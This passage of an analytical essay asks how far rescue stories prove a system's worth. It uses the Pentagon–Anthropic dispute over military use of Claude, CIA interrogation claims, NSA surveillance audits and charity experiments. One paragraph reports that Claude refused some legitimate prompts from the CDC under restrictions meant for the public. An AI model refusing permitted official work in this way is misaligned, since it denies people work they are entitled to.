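During these talks, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described a hypothetical emergency to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In Albergotti's account, hypersonic missiles are heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. Michael asked whether the company would refuse to help because of its rule about autonomous weapons.

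The two sides disagree about how Amodei answered. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should contact Anthropic during the attack and check. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives a defence official's paraphrase of the reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic called this account "patently false". People familiar with its view said it had offered a carve-out for missile defence, a narrow exception that leaves the general restriction in force. A spokesman said every version of the contract language Anthropic proposed would have allowed "missile defense and similar uses". Amodei and Michael exchanged the drafts by email, so someone with access to them could check this claim.

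The reports also differ about the weapon and the date. Albergotti describes hypersonic missiles and gives the date as early December. The Post describes an intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting "last month", which means January because the article is from the end of February. A later court declaration by Michael supports the December date. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the company's restrictions.

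Michael's declaration is better evidence of the date than of the answer, because he was one of the two negotiators, he wrote it for a lawsuit, and the passage the court quotes does not mention missiles. Both accounts may also be partly true. Anthropic may have offered a written exception for missile defence and a phone call for emergencies nobody had foreseen.

### "You can't lead tactical ops by exception"

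At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". If he refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei repeated that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence, but this did not settle the dispute. A Pentagon official told Albergotti that the argument had nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons and added, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

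This argument is serious because people who write a list of exceptions can include only the emergencies they have thought of. In a small example from 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and the district court saw no sign of malice or even carelessness. Still, restrictions designed for the general public had interfered with legitimate official work. A public-health agency can wait days for a fix, but a fix that slow would be useless against a missile that arrives in half an hour.

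Officials also objected to giving a supplier any say over military operations. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir, a defence contractor that had used Claude in the operation, about the model's role. A Palantir executive took this as disapproval and alerted the Pentagon. Michael later wrote that the episode made officials doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. A commander would have good reason to worry that a supplier might change its mind during an operation. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, who argued on principle that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

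Anthropic answered that its restrictions reflected what Claude could safely do. In a public statement, Amodei said current AI was not reliable enough to run weapons without endangering troops and civilians. There is also some independent evidence for caution. The Post describes a nuclear war game at King's College London in which many leading language models, including versions of Claude, quickly favoured launching warheads. This result hardly supports giving these models more authority over weapons, though the game did not test missile defence.

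Amodei also said that the law on domestic surveillance had not caught up with AI. If he is right, permission for all "lawful" uses offers less protection than it seems to, because it includes whatever the law has not yet dealt with. He pointed out that the two restricted uses had never been part of Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon. During those years the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret security clearance and praised its product. He also offered to help the military move to another supplier.

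Anthropic denied that it had objected to the Maduro operation, and the court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon so before the company was blacklisted. The evidence also suggests that Anthropic had less power to block military uses than officials feared. It could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model the military had already installed. Its restrictions existed only in the contract, so if missiles were coming, an officer could break the contract and deal with the legal dispute later, much as Gross's disobedient official would.

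But this doesn't fully answer the Pentagon, because engineers would have to connect the language model to the missile-defence system and test the connection before a missile was launched, and the contract would have to let them. Missile defence, like torture, needs an organisation. An exception written in advance is therefore far more useful than a promise to answer the phone, so the disagreement about what Amodei offered matters.

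### In court

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Anthropic was formally designated a supply-chain risk on 3 March. It sued in two courts under two different laws, with opposite results so far.

The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, and that the designation did not fit a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. By then the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The judge also pointed to an email that Michael sent Amodei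 the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to agreement on a contract. That is hard to reconcile with having just called the company an unacceptable threat to national security.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one, applying a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends on what Anthropic does, not why. Anthropic decides through training how each new version of Claude will behave, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority also thought Hegseth could reasonably prefer a clean break to a slow examination of every possible use.

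Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling gives other suppliers a strong reason not to ask for exceptions, because they could lose their military business by insisting on one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the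 executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force for now. Neither court had to decide whether a blanket permission to use Claude would be wise, and nobody disputes that the Pentagon may buy from someone else.

### Does the missile question work like the ticking bomb?

In some ways the argument from missile defence is better than the argument for torture. A missile in flight is an urgent danger, and there is no captive who might turn out to be the wrong man. Officials could still be mistaken about the attack. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. But firing an interceptor at nothing is a much smaller wrong than torturing an innocent person, as long as the automated response stops at defence.

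The weaker assumptions are that Claude would work and that there would be no alternative. Neither Albergotti nor the Post reports any evidence that a language model could help shoot down a missile. The United States also has missile defences that do not depend on Claude, and Hegseth told Amodei that he could choose from many other suppliers. But in February Claude was one of the few AI models available for classified work, so the Pentagon could not have replaced it immediately.

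Even if every assumption holds, the missile scenario justifies only letting the military use Claude for missile defence, which a carve-out allows. The Pentagon was asking for much more: "all lawful uses" would also cover autonomous attacks and surveillance when there is no missile. Someone who wants Claude to stop a missile has not agreed to those uses.

Once somebody can describe an emergency, as Michael did with the missile attack, the two sides can write an exception for it. The case for a blanket permission therefore rests on emergencies that nobody can describe yet. The Pentagon can reply that the missile attack was only meant to illustrate these, but it is a poor illustration because Michael had thought of it. Unforeseen emergencies may well happen, but it is hard to say how often, or how often a restriction on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would be what prevented a response.

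A contract could also fall between a short list of exceptions and no restrictions. It could let officers set aside the restrictions whenever lives were in immediate danger, without calling anyone first, provided they reported it afterwards. That would be close to how the Israeli judges treated necessity. It would not cover systems that engineers must build and test in advance, so missile defence would still need its own exception. It would also need a reviewer whom both sides trusted, and by February 2026 they trusted each other very little.

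The known military uses of Claude look different from the missile question. Anthropic says that the Pentagon has used its technology to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare. The United States chose to launch the raid that captured Maduro and was not facing an attack that it had minutes to stop. Albergotti and the Post both connect Claude with that raid, but neither describes what Claude did. Fox News reports that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 conflict with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions. This leaves open what Claude contributed, how often officers followed its suggestions, and what they would have done without it.

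None of this is evidence that the military misused Claude. Anthropic's contract allowed a good deal of intelligence and cyber work, and the company says it never objected to a particular operation. But a general permission mostly covers such work. Anyone deciding how broad the permission should be would learn more from a log of actual uses than from a hypothetical missile scenario, though any such log is presumably classified.

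## What a true rescue proves about a system

The missile attack in the Pentagon's argument never happened, but many rescue stories are true. Someone who has confirmed a story still has to decide how much it should change their opinion of the system. That depends mostly on how often people use the system and on what would have happened without it.

Evidence is strong when it is much more likely under one explanation than under another. A rescue is therefore only strong evidence that a system is good if a bad system would probably not have produced one.

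### One rescue in a million searches

Let *N* be the number of times people use a system and *p* the chance that any one use leads to a rescue. Each use then fails to produce a rescue with a chance of 1 − *p*. If the uses are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so:

*Chance of at least one rescue = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

Police use the invented camera-search tool a million times a year. A poor version, in which one search in a million leads to a rescue, has about a 63% chance of producing at least one rescue in a year. A version ten times as good, at one in 100,000, has a 99.995% chance.

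Owners of either tool will probably have a rescue story to tell. Suppose a council member thinks her city is equally likely to have the poor tool or the better one. Hearing that it has rescued somebody should raise her estimate of the chance that it is the better one only from 50% to about 61%.

With fewer searches, the same story would tell her more:

| Searches a year | Chance the poor tool has a story | Chance the better tool has a story | Chance it is the better tool, given a story |
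|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 99.995% | 61% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | almost 100% | 50% |

So a rescue during a small trial is good evidence about which tool is in use, while a rescue by a huge national network is almost worthless for that purpose. This is a problem because the huge network will produce far more rescue stories.

A year without a rescue would be much more informative. If a million searches that year led to no rescue, the council member could be nearly certain that she had the poor tool, because it has a 37% chance of producing no rescues in a year, while the better tool has less than one chance in 20,000. This assumes that the police would have announced any rescue they made, which seems likely.

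A full count is even stronger evidence. The better tool has about a 12.5% chance of producing exactly ten rescues in a year, and the poor tool has about one chance in ten million. A council member who learns that there were exactly ten therefore has evidence of more than a million to one in favour of the better tool. If she learns only that there was at least one, the evidence is 1.6 to one.

Real searches are not independent, since officers may run hundreds of them for one missing child. But the result depends almost entirely on each tool's expected number of rescues, *N* multiplied by *p*. Counting missing people instead of searches would change both *N* and *p* but leave the comparison much the same.

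### The best of ten stories

The council member is also unlikely to hear a typical case. If one of a tool's ten credited rescues is an abducted baby and most of the others are teenagers who had gone to stay with friends, the police chief will tell her about the baby. This isn't dishonest, and almost anyone would choose the same story.

Suppose that one credited rescue in ten is as dramatic and clear-cut as the baby's. A force with ten credited rescues has a 65% chance of having at least one like it, and a force with 50 has a 99.5% chance. The best story from a larger system will therefore tend to be more impressive, even if its average rescue is not. A listener can correct for some of this by asking about the last ten rescues instead of the best one.

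Often no complete list of rescues exists. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, noted that American officials had occasionally issued lists of thwarted terrorist attacks, but that nobody had tried to compile a comprehensive one from public sources. In 2006, President George W. Bush credited new counterterrorism programmes with foiling a series of plots, but his administration would not say which methods had foiled them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Interrogators Have Found Alleged Plots Here, Abroad*. Nobody outside the government could tell whether the examples were typical or whether the programmes deserved the credit.

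### Three added rescues out of ten

If only three of the camera tool's ten credited rescues are added rescues, meaning they would not have happened without it, the rate falls from one rescue in 100,000 searches to one in about 333,000. Anyone who counts all ten overestimates the tool's benefit by a factor of more than three.

Sometimes the order of events shows whether a rescue depended on the tool. If a neighbour had already phoned the police with the right address when an officer ran the search, the tool added nothing. More often there are only probabilities. Suppose police had a 70% chance of finding each of ten missing people by other means. The tool would then have added three rescues on average, but nobody could say which ones. All ten families might sincerely believe that the tool saved their child, and on average seven would be wrong.

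This means that an auditor can sometimes estimate the total without settling any individual case. If towns without the cameras find 90 of every 100 missing people in time, and otherwise similar towns with them find 93, the cameras add about three rescues per 100 cases. The hard part is making sure that the towns are similar. Without such a comparison, an auditor can credit the cameras with far too many rescues. If officers run a camera search in all 100 cases, the search will appear in the files of all 93 people they find.

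### Women who believe a mammogram saved them

Cancer screening shows how a whole population can give a system too much credit. A mammogram is an X-ray used to find breast cancer before a woman has symptoms. Some of the cancers it finds would have killed her without early treatment. Others grow so slowly that she would have died of something else without ever noticing them. Doctors call it overdiagnosis when a mammogram finds one of these. Since doctors usually cannot tell which kind a woman has, they treat both. A woman treated for a harmless cancer survives and naturally believes that the mammogram saved her life.

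In 2011 the physician Gilbert Welch and his co-author Brittney Frankel estimated how often a woman whose breast cancer was found by screening is right to believe that screening saved her life. They calculated that screening 100,000 women aged 50 would detect breast cancer in 1,910 of them over the next ten years. If screening reduces deaths from breast cancer by 20%, it would prevent about 250 deaths in the same group. That is 13% of the 1,910, so about one in eight women with a cancer found by screening would owe her life to it. If screening reduces deaths by only 5%, the figure is 3%. Their estimates for women of other ages were all below 25%.

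The remaining women had a cancer that doctors could have treated just as successfully later, that killed them despite early detection, or that would never have harmed them. Saving 250 lives in 100,000 is a substantial benefit, so the result is no argument for abolishing mammograms. But estimating that benefit by counting grateful survivors would be a serious mistake.

Angela Raffle and Muir Gray, who have written about screening programmes, describe a "popularity paradox". Overdiagnosis makes screening more popular, because the more harmless cancers a programme finds, the more people believe they owe it their lives. A camera network could gain popularity in the same way. If police treated every teenager who was an hour late home as a missing person and searched for the car, the network would soon be credited with many more rescues, mostly of teenagers who were on their way home.

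### Murad, West and Zubaydah

The same doubts about credit apply to real stories that people have offered as ticking-bomb cases. Luban (2008) complains in *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb* that the scenario presents a cartoonish hypothetical as reality. The scenario's defenders can cite actual cases, and he re-examined three of them.

The best-known case is that of Abdul Hakim Murad. In January 1995, after a chemical fire in a Manila flat, Philippine police found bomb-making materials and arrested him. That night they also seized a laptop with details of a plot to destroy about a dozen airliners over the Pacific, and they closed down the bomb factory. They then tortured Murad for weeks, and writers later credited the torture with preventing the attacks. Murad may well have told his torturers something useful, but the most important blow to the plot came before the torture. Weeks of torture would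 also have been far too slow if a bomb had been about to explode.

The second case concerns Allen West, an American lieutenant colonel in Iraq. In August 2003 West heard that an Iraqi policeman, Yehiya Hamoodi, was involved in a plan to ambush him. West's soldiers beat Hamoodi, and West fired a pistol near his head. Hamoodi then named several people, and no ambush took place. West's supporters concluded that he had saved his men. But soldiers who searched the home of one of the people Hamoodi named found no evidence of a plot. Hamoodi later said he had made up his answers out of fear, and West conceded that he might have been wrong about the policeman.

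The absence of an ambush proves very little, because there would have been no ambush whether West had stopped a real plot or there had never been a plot.

In 2002, Abu Zubaydah, whom American officials took for a senior member of al-Qaeda, became the first prisoner in the CIA's secret detention programme. The CIA subjected him to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a prisoner's covered face so that he feels he is drowning. Bush administration officials said that his interrogation had led to several captures, a claim that has since been audited more thoroughly than almost any other rescue story.

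### Twenty successes the CIA claimed

The CIA encouraged officials to judge its interrogation programme by examples. In a briefing for President Bush in November 2007, it wrote that "reporting statistics alone" would not measure the techniques fairly, and listed eight pieces of intelligence, seven of which concerned particular plots or captures. Three years earlier, it had told the national security adviser that the techniques worked, but that there was "no way to conduct" an independent study of whether they did.

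The examples also had a legal purpose. In 2005 a Justice Department lawyer told the CIA that case studies would be "quite helpful", because the legal standard required him to balance the techniques against the government's need for information. The department then relied on the CIA's claims when it found the techniques lawful.

Three earlier reviews had assessed whether the techniques worked, but none had checked the examples. The reviewers interviewed programme staff and read documents those staff had written. In March 2009, the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence voted 14 to 1 to begin its own review, according to the Congressional Record (2014). That review produced the *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014).

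The committee's staff read more than six million pages of CIA records and reviewed 20 successes that the CIA claimed for the techniques. They selected 20 documents in which the CIA had told the White House, Congress and others between 2003 and 2009 that the techniques worked, and identified the eight claimed successes that the CIA cited most often in them. One of the eight, stopping a plot against Heathrow Airport, appeared in all 20 documents.

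For each rescue credited to the techniques, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked whether they had produced information that was unavailable elsewhere and that led to the capture or stopped the plot. In other words, it asked whether the rescue would have happened without them.

The committee concluded that all 20 claims were "wrong in fundamental respects". In some cases, the success had no connection with anything a detainee said during or after harsh interrogation. In the others, the government already had the information from another source, or the detainee had provided it before the harsh interrogation began. Some of the plots were never feasible or never got beyond an idea.

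The committee also calculated the statistics that the CIA had played down. Of the 39 detainees known to have undergone the techniques, seven produced no intelligence reports. Five of the 119 detainees in the programme produced more than 40% of all the detainees' reports, and two of those five had not undergone the techniques. This shows that detainees could provide a great deal of information without the techniques, but it is not a controlled comparison, because interrogators may have used the harshest methods on the people least willing to talk.

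#### The dirty bomb

In May 2002, FBI agents arrested José Padilla, an American citizen, when he landed in Chicago. Attorney General John Ashcroft announced in June that Padilla had planned to set off a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Later the same day, senior officials said the plot had never got past early planning, according to *U.S. Announces It Uncovered 'Dirty Bomb' Plot* (Wagner, 2002). Seventeen of the committee's 20 documents cited Padilla's capture and the end of his plots as proof that the techniques worked.

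The dates do not fit the claim that the CIA's enhanced techniques led to Padilla's capture. According to the committee, a foreign government first warned the CIA about Padilla. Eight days later, in April 2002, Zubaydah told FBI agents about two men with a plan for an attack, though he did not give their real names. The CIA started using the techniques on Zubaydah in August, when Padilla had been in custody for almost three months. When the arrest was announced, Ashcroft credited "multiple, independent, corroborating sources", according to PBS NewsHour's *U.S. Arrests Man Allegedly Planning Attack* (2002).

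The danger was also smaller than it sounded. Padilla and an associate took their idea from a satirical article called "How to Make an H-bomb", which told readers to enrich uranium by swinging it around their heads in a bucket for 45 minutes. CIA and government laboratory experts thought anyone who followed the instructions would probably die without producing a nuclear explosion. But Padilla was not harmless, since Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, gave him money to blow up apartment buildings with natural gas instead.

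Six Republican senators, including Chambliss and Burr, disputed the study's methods and findings in *Minority Views of Vice Chairman Chambliss*. On Padilla, they objected that interrogators had deprived Zubaydah of sleep in April, before he described the two men, and that sleep deprivation later became one of the enhanced techniques. This is a fair objection to the claim that he talked without any coercion. But it does not support the CIA's claim about the programme it began in August, and the foreign government's warning still came first.

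Padilla's case also helped to justify the techniques before they were approved. A Justice Department memorandum of 1 August 2002 argued that an interrogator charged with torture might plead necessity, and said that interrogating al-Qaeda prisoners had allegedly helped the authorities to track Padilla. Jay Bybee, who signed the memorandum, approved the techniques for use on Zubaydah the same day. He later called the ticking time bomb a "real world" scenario and pointed to Padilla's arrest. The CIA later credited the techniques with that arrest, although it happened before Bybee approved them.

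#### The consulate in Karachi

President Bush said in 2006 that the programme had helped to stop an attack on the American consulate in Karachi, Pakistan. The information came from two al-Qaeda members, Ammar al-Baluchi and Khallad bin Attash, whom the CIA interrogated harshly in May 2003. They did describe plans to attack the consulate and other Western targets.

But Pakistani officials had obtained the same information from both men weeks earlier and passed it to the CIA, according to the Star-Advertiser's *The CIA’s Claims and What the Committee Found*. CIA officers in Pakistan cabled that they already knew most of it and that the consulate had increased its security. The committee found that the plot ended in April 2003, when Pakistani authorities arrested its remaining leaders.

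Both men knew about a real plot and described it after harsh interrogation. The story that the interrogation saved lives fails because of what happened a few weeks earlier in another country's custody. Listeners who heard only about the plot and the interrogation could not have guessed this, so they would reasonably believe the story.

### The CIA's reply

The CIA (2013) rejected the committee's verdict. Its reviewers found that the agency had described 11 of the 20 successes accurately throughout. In four cases it had used imprecise language or made errors that did not affect the main point, and in each of four others it had made one isolated mistake. It admitted to misrepresenting only the Karachi case. The CIA had said the information "helped stop a planned attack" on the consulate, when it should have said the information revealed plotting and prompted further security measures.

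It also criticised the committee's choice of examples. Some came from claims the CIA had made only once, while the committee left out others that appeared seven times in the same documents. If so, the 20 examples do not perfectly represent the CIA's case, which weakens any conclusion about the programme as a whole. But this does not strengthen the CIA's claims about the eight successes it had cited most often.

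The committee had not interviewed any CIA officials for the study, because a criminal investigation was under way and the CIA would not compel its staff to appear, so it drew on earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general. Written records are usually good evidence of when a detainee said something, but weaker evidence of why an analyst suddenly thought an old name was important. The lack of new interviews therefore matters more in some cases than in others.

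American forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011 after finding him through his courier, Abu Ahmad al-Kuwaiti. The Senate Intelligence Committee showed that the CIA already had a good deal of information about al-Kuwaiti in 2002 and was monitoring his phone number and email address by the end of that year. A detainee named Hassan Ghul later described al-Kuwaiti as bin Laden's closest assistant, before the CIA used harsh techniques on Ghul. The CIA (2014) replied that another detainee, Ammar al-Baluchi, was the first to reveal that al-Kuwaiti carried messages for bin Laden after bin Laden left Afghanistan, and that al-Baluchi did so after undergoing the techniques. Without that information, the CIA argued, al-Kuwaiti had looked like one of many associates.

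Both accounts could be true. Al-Baluchi's information may have made analysts look again at what they already had, and Ghul might have led them to the same conclusion without it. The courier case is a better example for the CIA than Padilla or Karachi, but it is still weak evidence that the techniques were necessary.

In 2009 the CIA told the committee's chairman that "most, if not all" of the timely intelligence from detainees would not have come to light by other means. By 2013 it had changed its position and said that whether other means would have worked was unknowable. The later position is reasonable for a single case, but it does not justify the earlier claim.

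The CIA also confused the value of questioning detainees with the value of questioning them harshly. It defended the value of what detainees told it, and the committee counted 5,874 intelligence reports each based on a single detainee's information. But the alternative to harsh interrogation was to question detainees in other ways, as the FBI had done with Zubaydah. The CIA agreed that it had never comprehensively analysed how well the harsh techniques worked compared with other approaches. It had also allowed the contractors who designed the techniques to assess their effectiveness.

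Several organisations can claim the same success. The CIA credited its interrogations with the 2003 capture in Thailand of Hambali, an Indonesian militant leader. According to the Lincoln Daily News, the Senate Intelligence Committee traced part of the trail to Pakistani interrogators who had gained a prisoner's trust, and part to a CIA source. Thailand also claimed credit, citing tip-offs from local people. Each may have contributed, but adding up the successes each one claims would count the capture several times.

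### The 54 plots

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of ordinary Americans. These records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. If one of 22 authorised officials reasonably suspected that a number was linked to terrorism, analysts could look up the numbers it had been in contact with, then those numbers' contacts, and then the contacts of those contacts. If each number had been in contact with 100 others, a single search could reach about a million numbers.

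The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, defended the agency's surveillance by saying that it had helped in 54 terrorism cases around the world. The total covered both the agency's phone records, which had played a part in 12 of the cases, and a separate programme that intercepted foreigners' communications. Only 13 of the 54 cases had any connection with the United States. Of the 54, 12 concerned support for terrorists, such as money, rather than plots. People often repeated the claim as 54 plots stopped by the phone records.

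The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, then examined what the phone records had contributed. Its chairman told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014) that the board had not found "a single instance" involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. He said it also knew of no case in which they had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack.

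The board found one arguable exception in seven years, the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. The records may have helped to identify him as a previously unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. In 2020 a federal appeals court said the classified record did not support the impression that officials' public statements had given of the programme's role in his case.

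The programme had some value that a list of plots would miss. It gave investigators extra leads on the contacts of known suspects. Investigators could also use it to rule out an American connection to a foreign plot, which let them concentrate on other threats. But the board found that the leads largely duplicated what the FBI was already gathering. It also doubted that Americans should accept the collection of all their phone records for help in cases that did not threaten the United States. The board recommended ending the programme, though two of its five members disagreed with this and with part of its analysis.

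Medine also said that the board had seen no sign that the NSA was deliberately misusing the records. The officials who cited the 54 cases may well have believed that the surveillance was essential, since it had appeared in the files of so many successful investigations.

### Audits that upheld the claims

The same privacy board reached a very different verdict five months later, which shows that its standard for such stories could be met. In July 2014 it reported on the programme under Section 702 of the American surveillance law, which lets the NSA collect the communications of particular foreigners outside the United States with the help of American companies. Among the cases the board reviewed, the programme had supported an existing investigation in about 20 and provided the first clue to terrorists or plots unknown to the government in about 30. By a rough count, the cases had led to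 well over a hundred arrests.

In 2009, the NSA was using Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to monitor an email address used by an al-Qaeda operative in Pakistan. It intercepted a message from someone in the United States who urgently wanted advice on making explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, a Colorado resident who was planning to bomb the New York subway, and followed and later arrested him. Critics have pointed out that a British investigation had uncovered the email address, and that the government could have monitored it under a traditional court order. The case is therefore strong evidence that monitoring the account was useful, but weaker evidence that Section 702 was necessary to do so.

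David Anderson, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined four powers to collect or access data in bulk. His *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, published in August 2016, drew on about 60 case studies and internal documents from the intelligence agencies. He asked whether the agencies could have achieved the same results in other ways, and concluded that the alternatives would often have been slower, riskier or less effective. He found a proven operational case for three of the powers. For the fourth, hacking equipment in bulk, he found a distinct case that was not yet proven, because the agencies had hardly used it.

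One of the three powers Anderson upheld was the bulk collection of communications data, which includes the kind of phone records the American board had found almost useless. The type of data therefore does not explain the different verdicts. The two countries' agencies used the data differently and had different alternatives to it, which an auditor who looks only at the technology would miss.

The claims that survived had better evidence of what the government knew before the programme contributed. In the Section 702 cases, the board could often see that the government had known nothing about a suspect until the programme found him. With the American phone records, it repeatedly found that the FBI already knew about the suspect or could easily have got the same records another way. Anderson said less about whether the British powers were worth having overall, because the government had asked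 him whether they were useful, not whether they justified the intrusion.

In all these audits, the agencies knew the secret facts best and chose or supplied much of the evidence, which could have made their programmes look better than they were. The Senate committee also could not directly search intelligence unrelated to the CIA's programme. It argued that such access would probably have strengthened its findings by revealing more alternative sources.

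### When one story is enough

A single story can prove that something is possible. If a critic says that plate readers could never help find a kidnapped child, one well-documented recovery proves the critic wrong. The Wright brothers' first powered flight lasted 12 seconds, which was enough to show that such machines could fly, though passengers would also have needed to know how safe they were.

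A story can also establish that a rescue would not have happened without the system, if records show how the system led to it and that nothing else could have worked in time. Suppose a child is locked in a van with an hour's air. Nobody has seen the van, no one has phoned the police, and its owner is not a suspect. A camera search at 2.10 in the morning finds its number plate outside a warehouse, and officers open the doors at 2.40. Without the search, the child would almost certainly have died.

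That story's strength comes mostly from the times and the absence of other leads, and somebody has to check both in records made before the rescue. Once officers know where the van was, they may mistake a vague tip they ignored for a clue that would have led them there anyway, or forget that they received it. The CIA's cables from Karachi were such good evidence because the officers wrote them at the time, without knowing that a president would later mention the case in a speech.

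Even the child in the van counts as only one added rescue, and nobody can tell from the story whether the next one will come after a thousand searches or ten million. To estimate that, the police would need to log every search, including those that found nothing, and record what other leads they had before running it.

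## Whether an identified victim changes what people choose

A council member can understand that the child in the van counts as only one added rescue and still vote for the cameras because of that child. Experiments can test whether people choose this way, and most of the relevant ones are about charity. Researchers pay participants a few dollars, then compare donations to a particular child with donations to a cause described only in statistics.

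Schelling proposed the contrast in 1968 but did not test it. His explanation, which Jenni and Loewenstein quote, was that "the more we know, the more we care". The usual illustration is Jessica McClure, a toddler who was trapped in a Texas well for 58 hours in 1987. Strangers sent her family more than $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein thought similar sums spent on preventive health care could save hundreds of children.

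The "Baby Jessica" case is weak evidence for the effect. It became the standard example because people gave so much, and nobody counts the named children whose appeals raised almost nothing. For much the same reason, one rescue is weak evidence for a camera network.

### Four ways in which Jessica differs from a statistic

Jenni and Loewenstein noticed that identified victims differ from statistical ones in several ways, any of which might explain why people care more about the identified ones.

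- **Vividness:** Television viewers knew Jessica's age and saw her parents.
- **Certainty:** She would die unless somebody acted, whereas a new guardrail might save nobody this year.
- **Share of the group saved:** Getting her out would save every child in the well, or one out of one.
- **Timing:** People decided what to do after the accident, not before it.

A rescue story can have all four features. The missing girl in Moody had an age and a home town, she was already in danger when the police searched for her, and finding her saved everyone in that particular danger. A skilled storyteller can also make it sound certain that she would otherwise have been harmed. The people the cameras might save or harm next year have none of these features.

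To separate the four causes, Jenni and Loewenstein asked 127 people to judge pairs of imaginary risks that differed in only one way. Some people rated each risk separately, with the pairs split up, and others compared the two directly.

Describing the victim more vividly made almost no difference to how important people thought a rescue was. In one scenario, a person injured in a road accident needed a helicopter, and in the other, the victim was a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. Of the 85 people who rated both, 64 rated the rescues equally important, 13 rated the anonymous victim's rescue higher, and eight rated the secretary's higher.

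Whether the deaths were certain had a small effect. People who rated the risks separately were more concerned about ten certain deaths from contaminated yogurt than about an average of ten deaths from an allergy, but this difference faded when people compared the two directly. More people favoured preventing a poisoning than treating one, contrary to the prediction about timing.

The share of the group saved had the clearest effect. About half the participants thought it more important to save all 25 people who die each year at one motorway interchange than to save 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads. Only about one in eight preferred the reverse. The preference was just as strong when people compared the programmes directly and could see that both saved 25 lives. In a second experiment, at Pittsburgh airport, people gave higher priority to preventing two pedestrian deaths when they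 read that these were two of four deaths at an intersection than when they read that they were two of 1,700 in the state. This result narrowly missed statistical significance.

Part of this preference may be sensible. Jenni and Loewenstein acknowledged that a programme that removes a danger completely might sound more believable or better value. But they also pointed out that the size of the group often depends on how it is described. The girl in Moody was the only member if the group is the children in that car, but one of a great many if it is all the teenagers reported missing in America that year. The storyteller chooses the group, and one who wants to impress will choose the smallest.

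### A number drawn from a bag

A name or photograph identifies a victim, but it also gives people information about them. People might give more to a named girl because they like girls of that age, not because she is a particular person. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) identified a victim without giving any information about them.

In one experiment, students each received tokens worth $10, and half then lost everything by drawing a card. Each student who had kept the money could share it with one who had lost it, known only by a number. Some drew that number from a bag before deciding how much to give, and others drew it immediately afterwards. Students who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it afterwards.

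They then tested the idea on 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh, using a real charity that builds houses for poor families. A letter described four families and said either that the charity had already chosen which one would get the next house or that it would choose soon. Neither version revealed which family. People gave $2.93 of their $5 when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not.

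This is the purest test of identification, and it suggests that people slightly favor anyone whose fate is already settled. That gives the child in a rescue story an advantage over people whom officers will wrongly stop next year, but it gives the same advantage to a motorist whom officers wrongly stopped last year, if somebody tells the council about him.

### What happened when people saw the statistics

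Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) report the best-known experiments in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter from the charity Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and description of one African girl, and others had facts about food shortages affecting millions. People who read about the girl gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 from those who read the facts.

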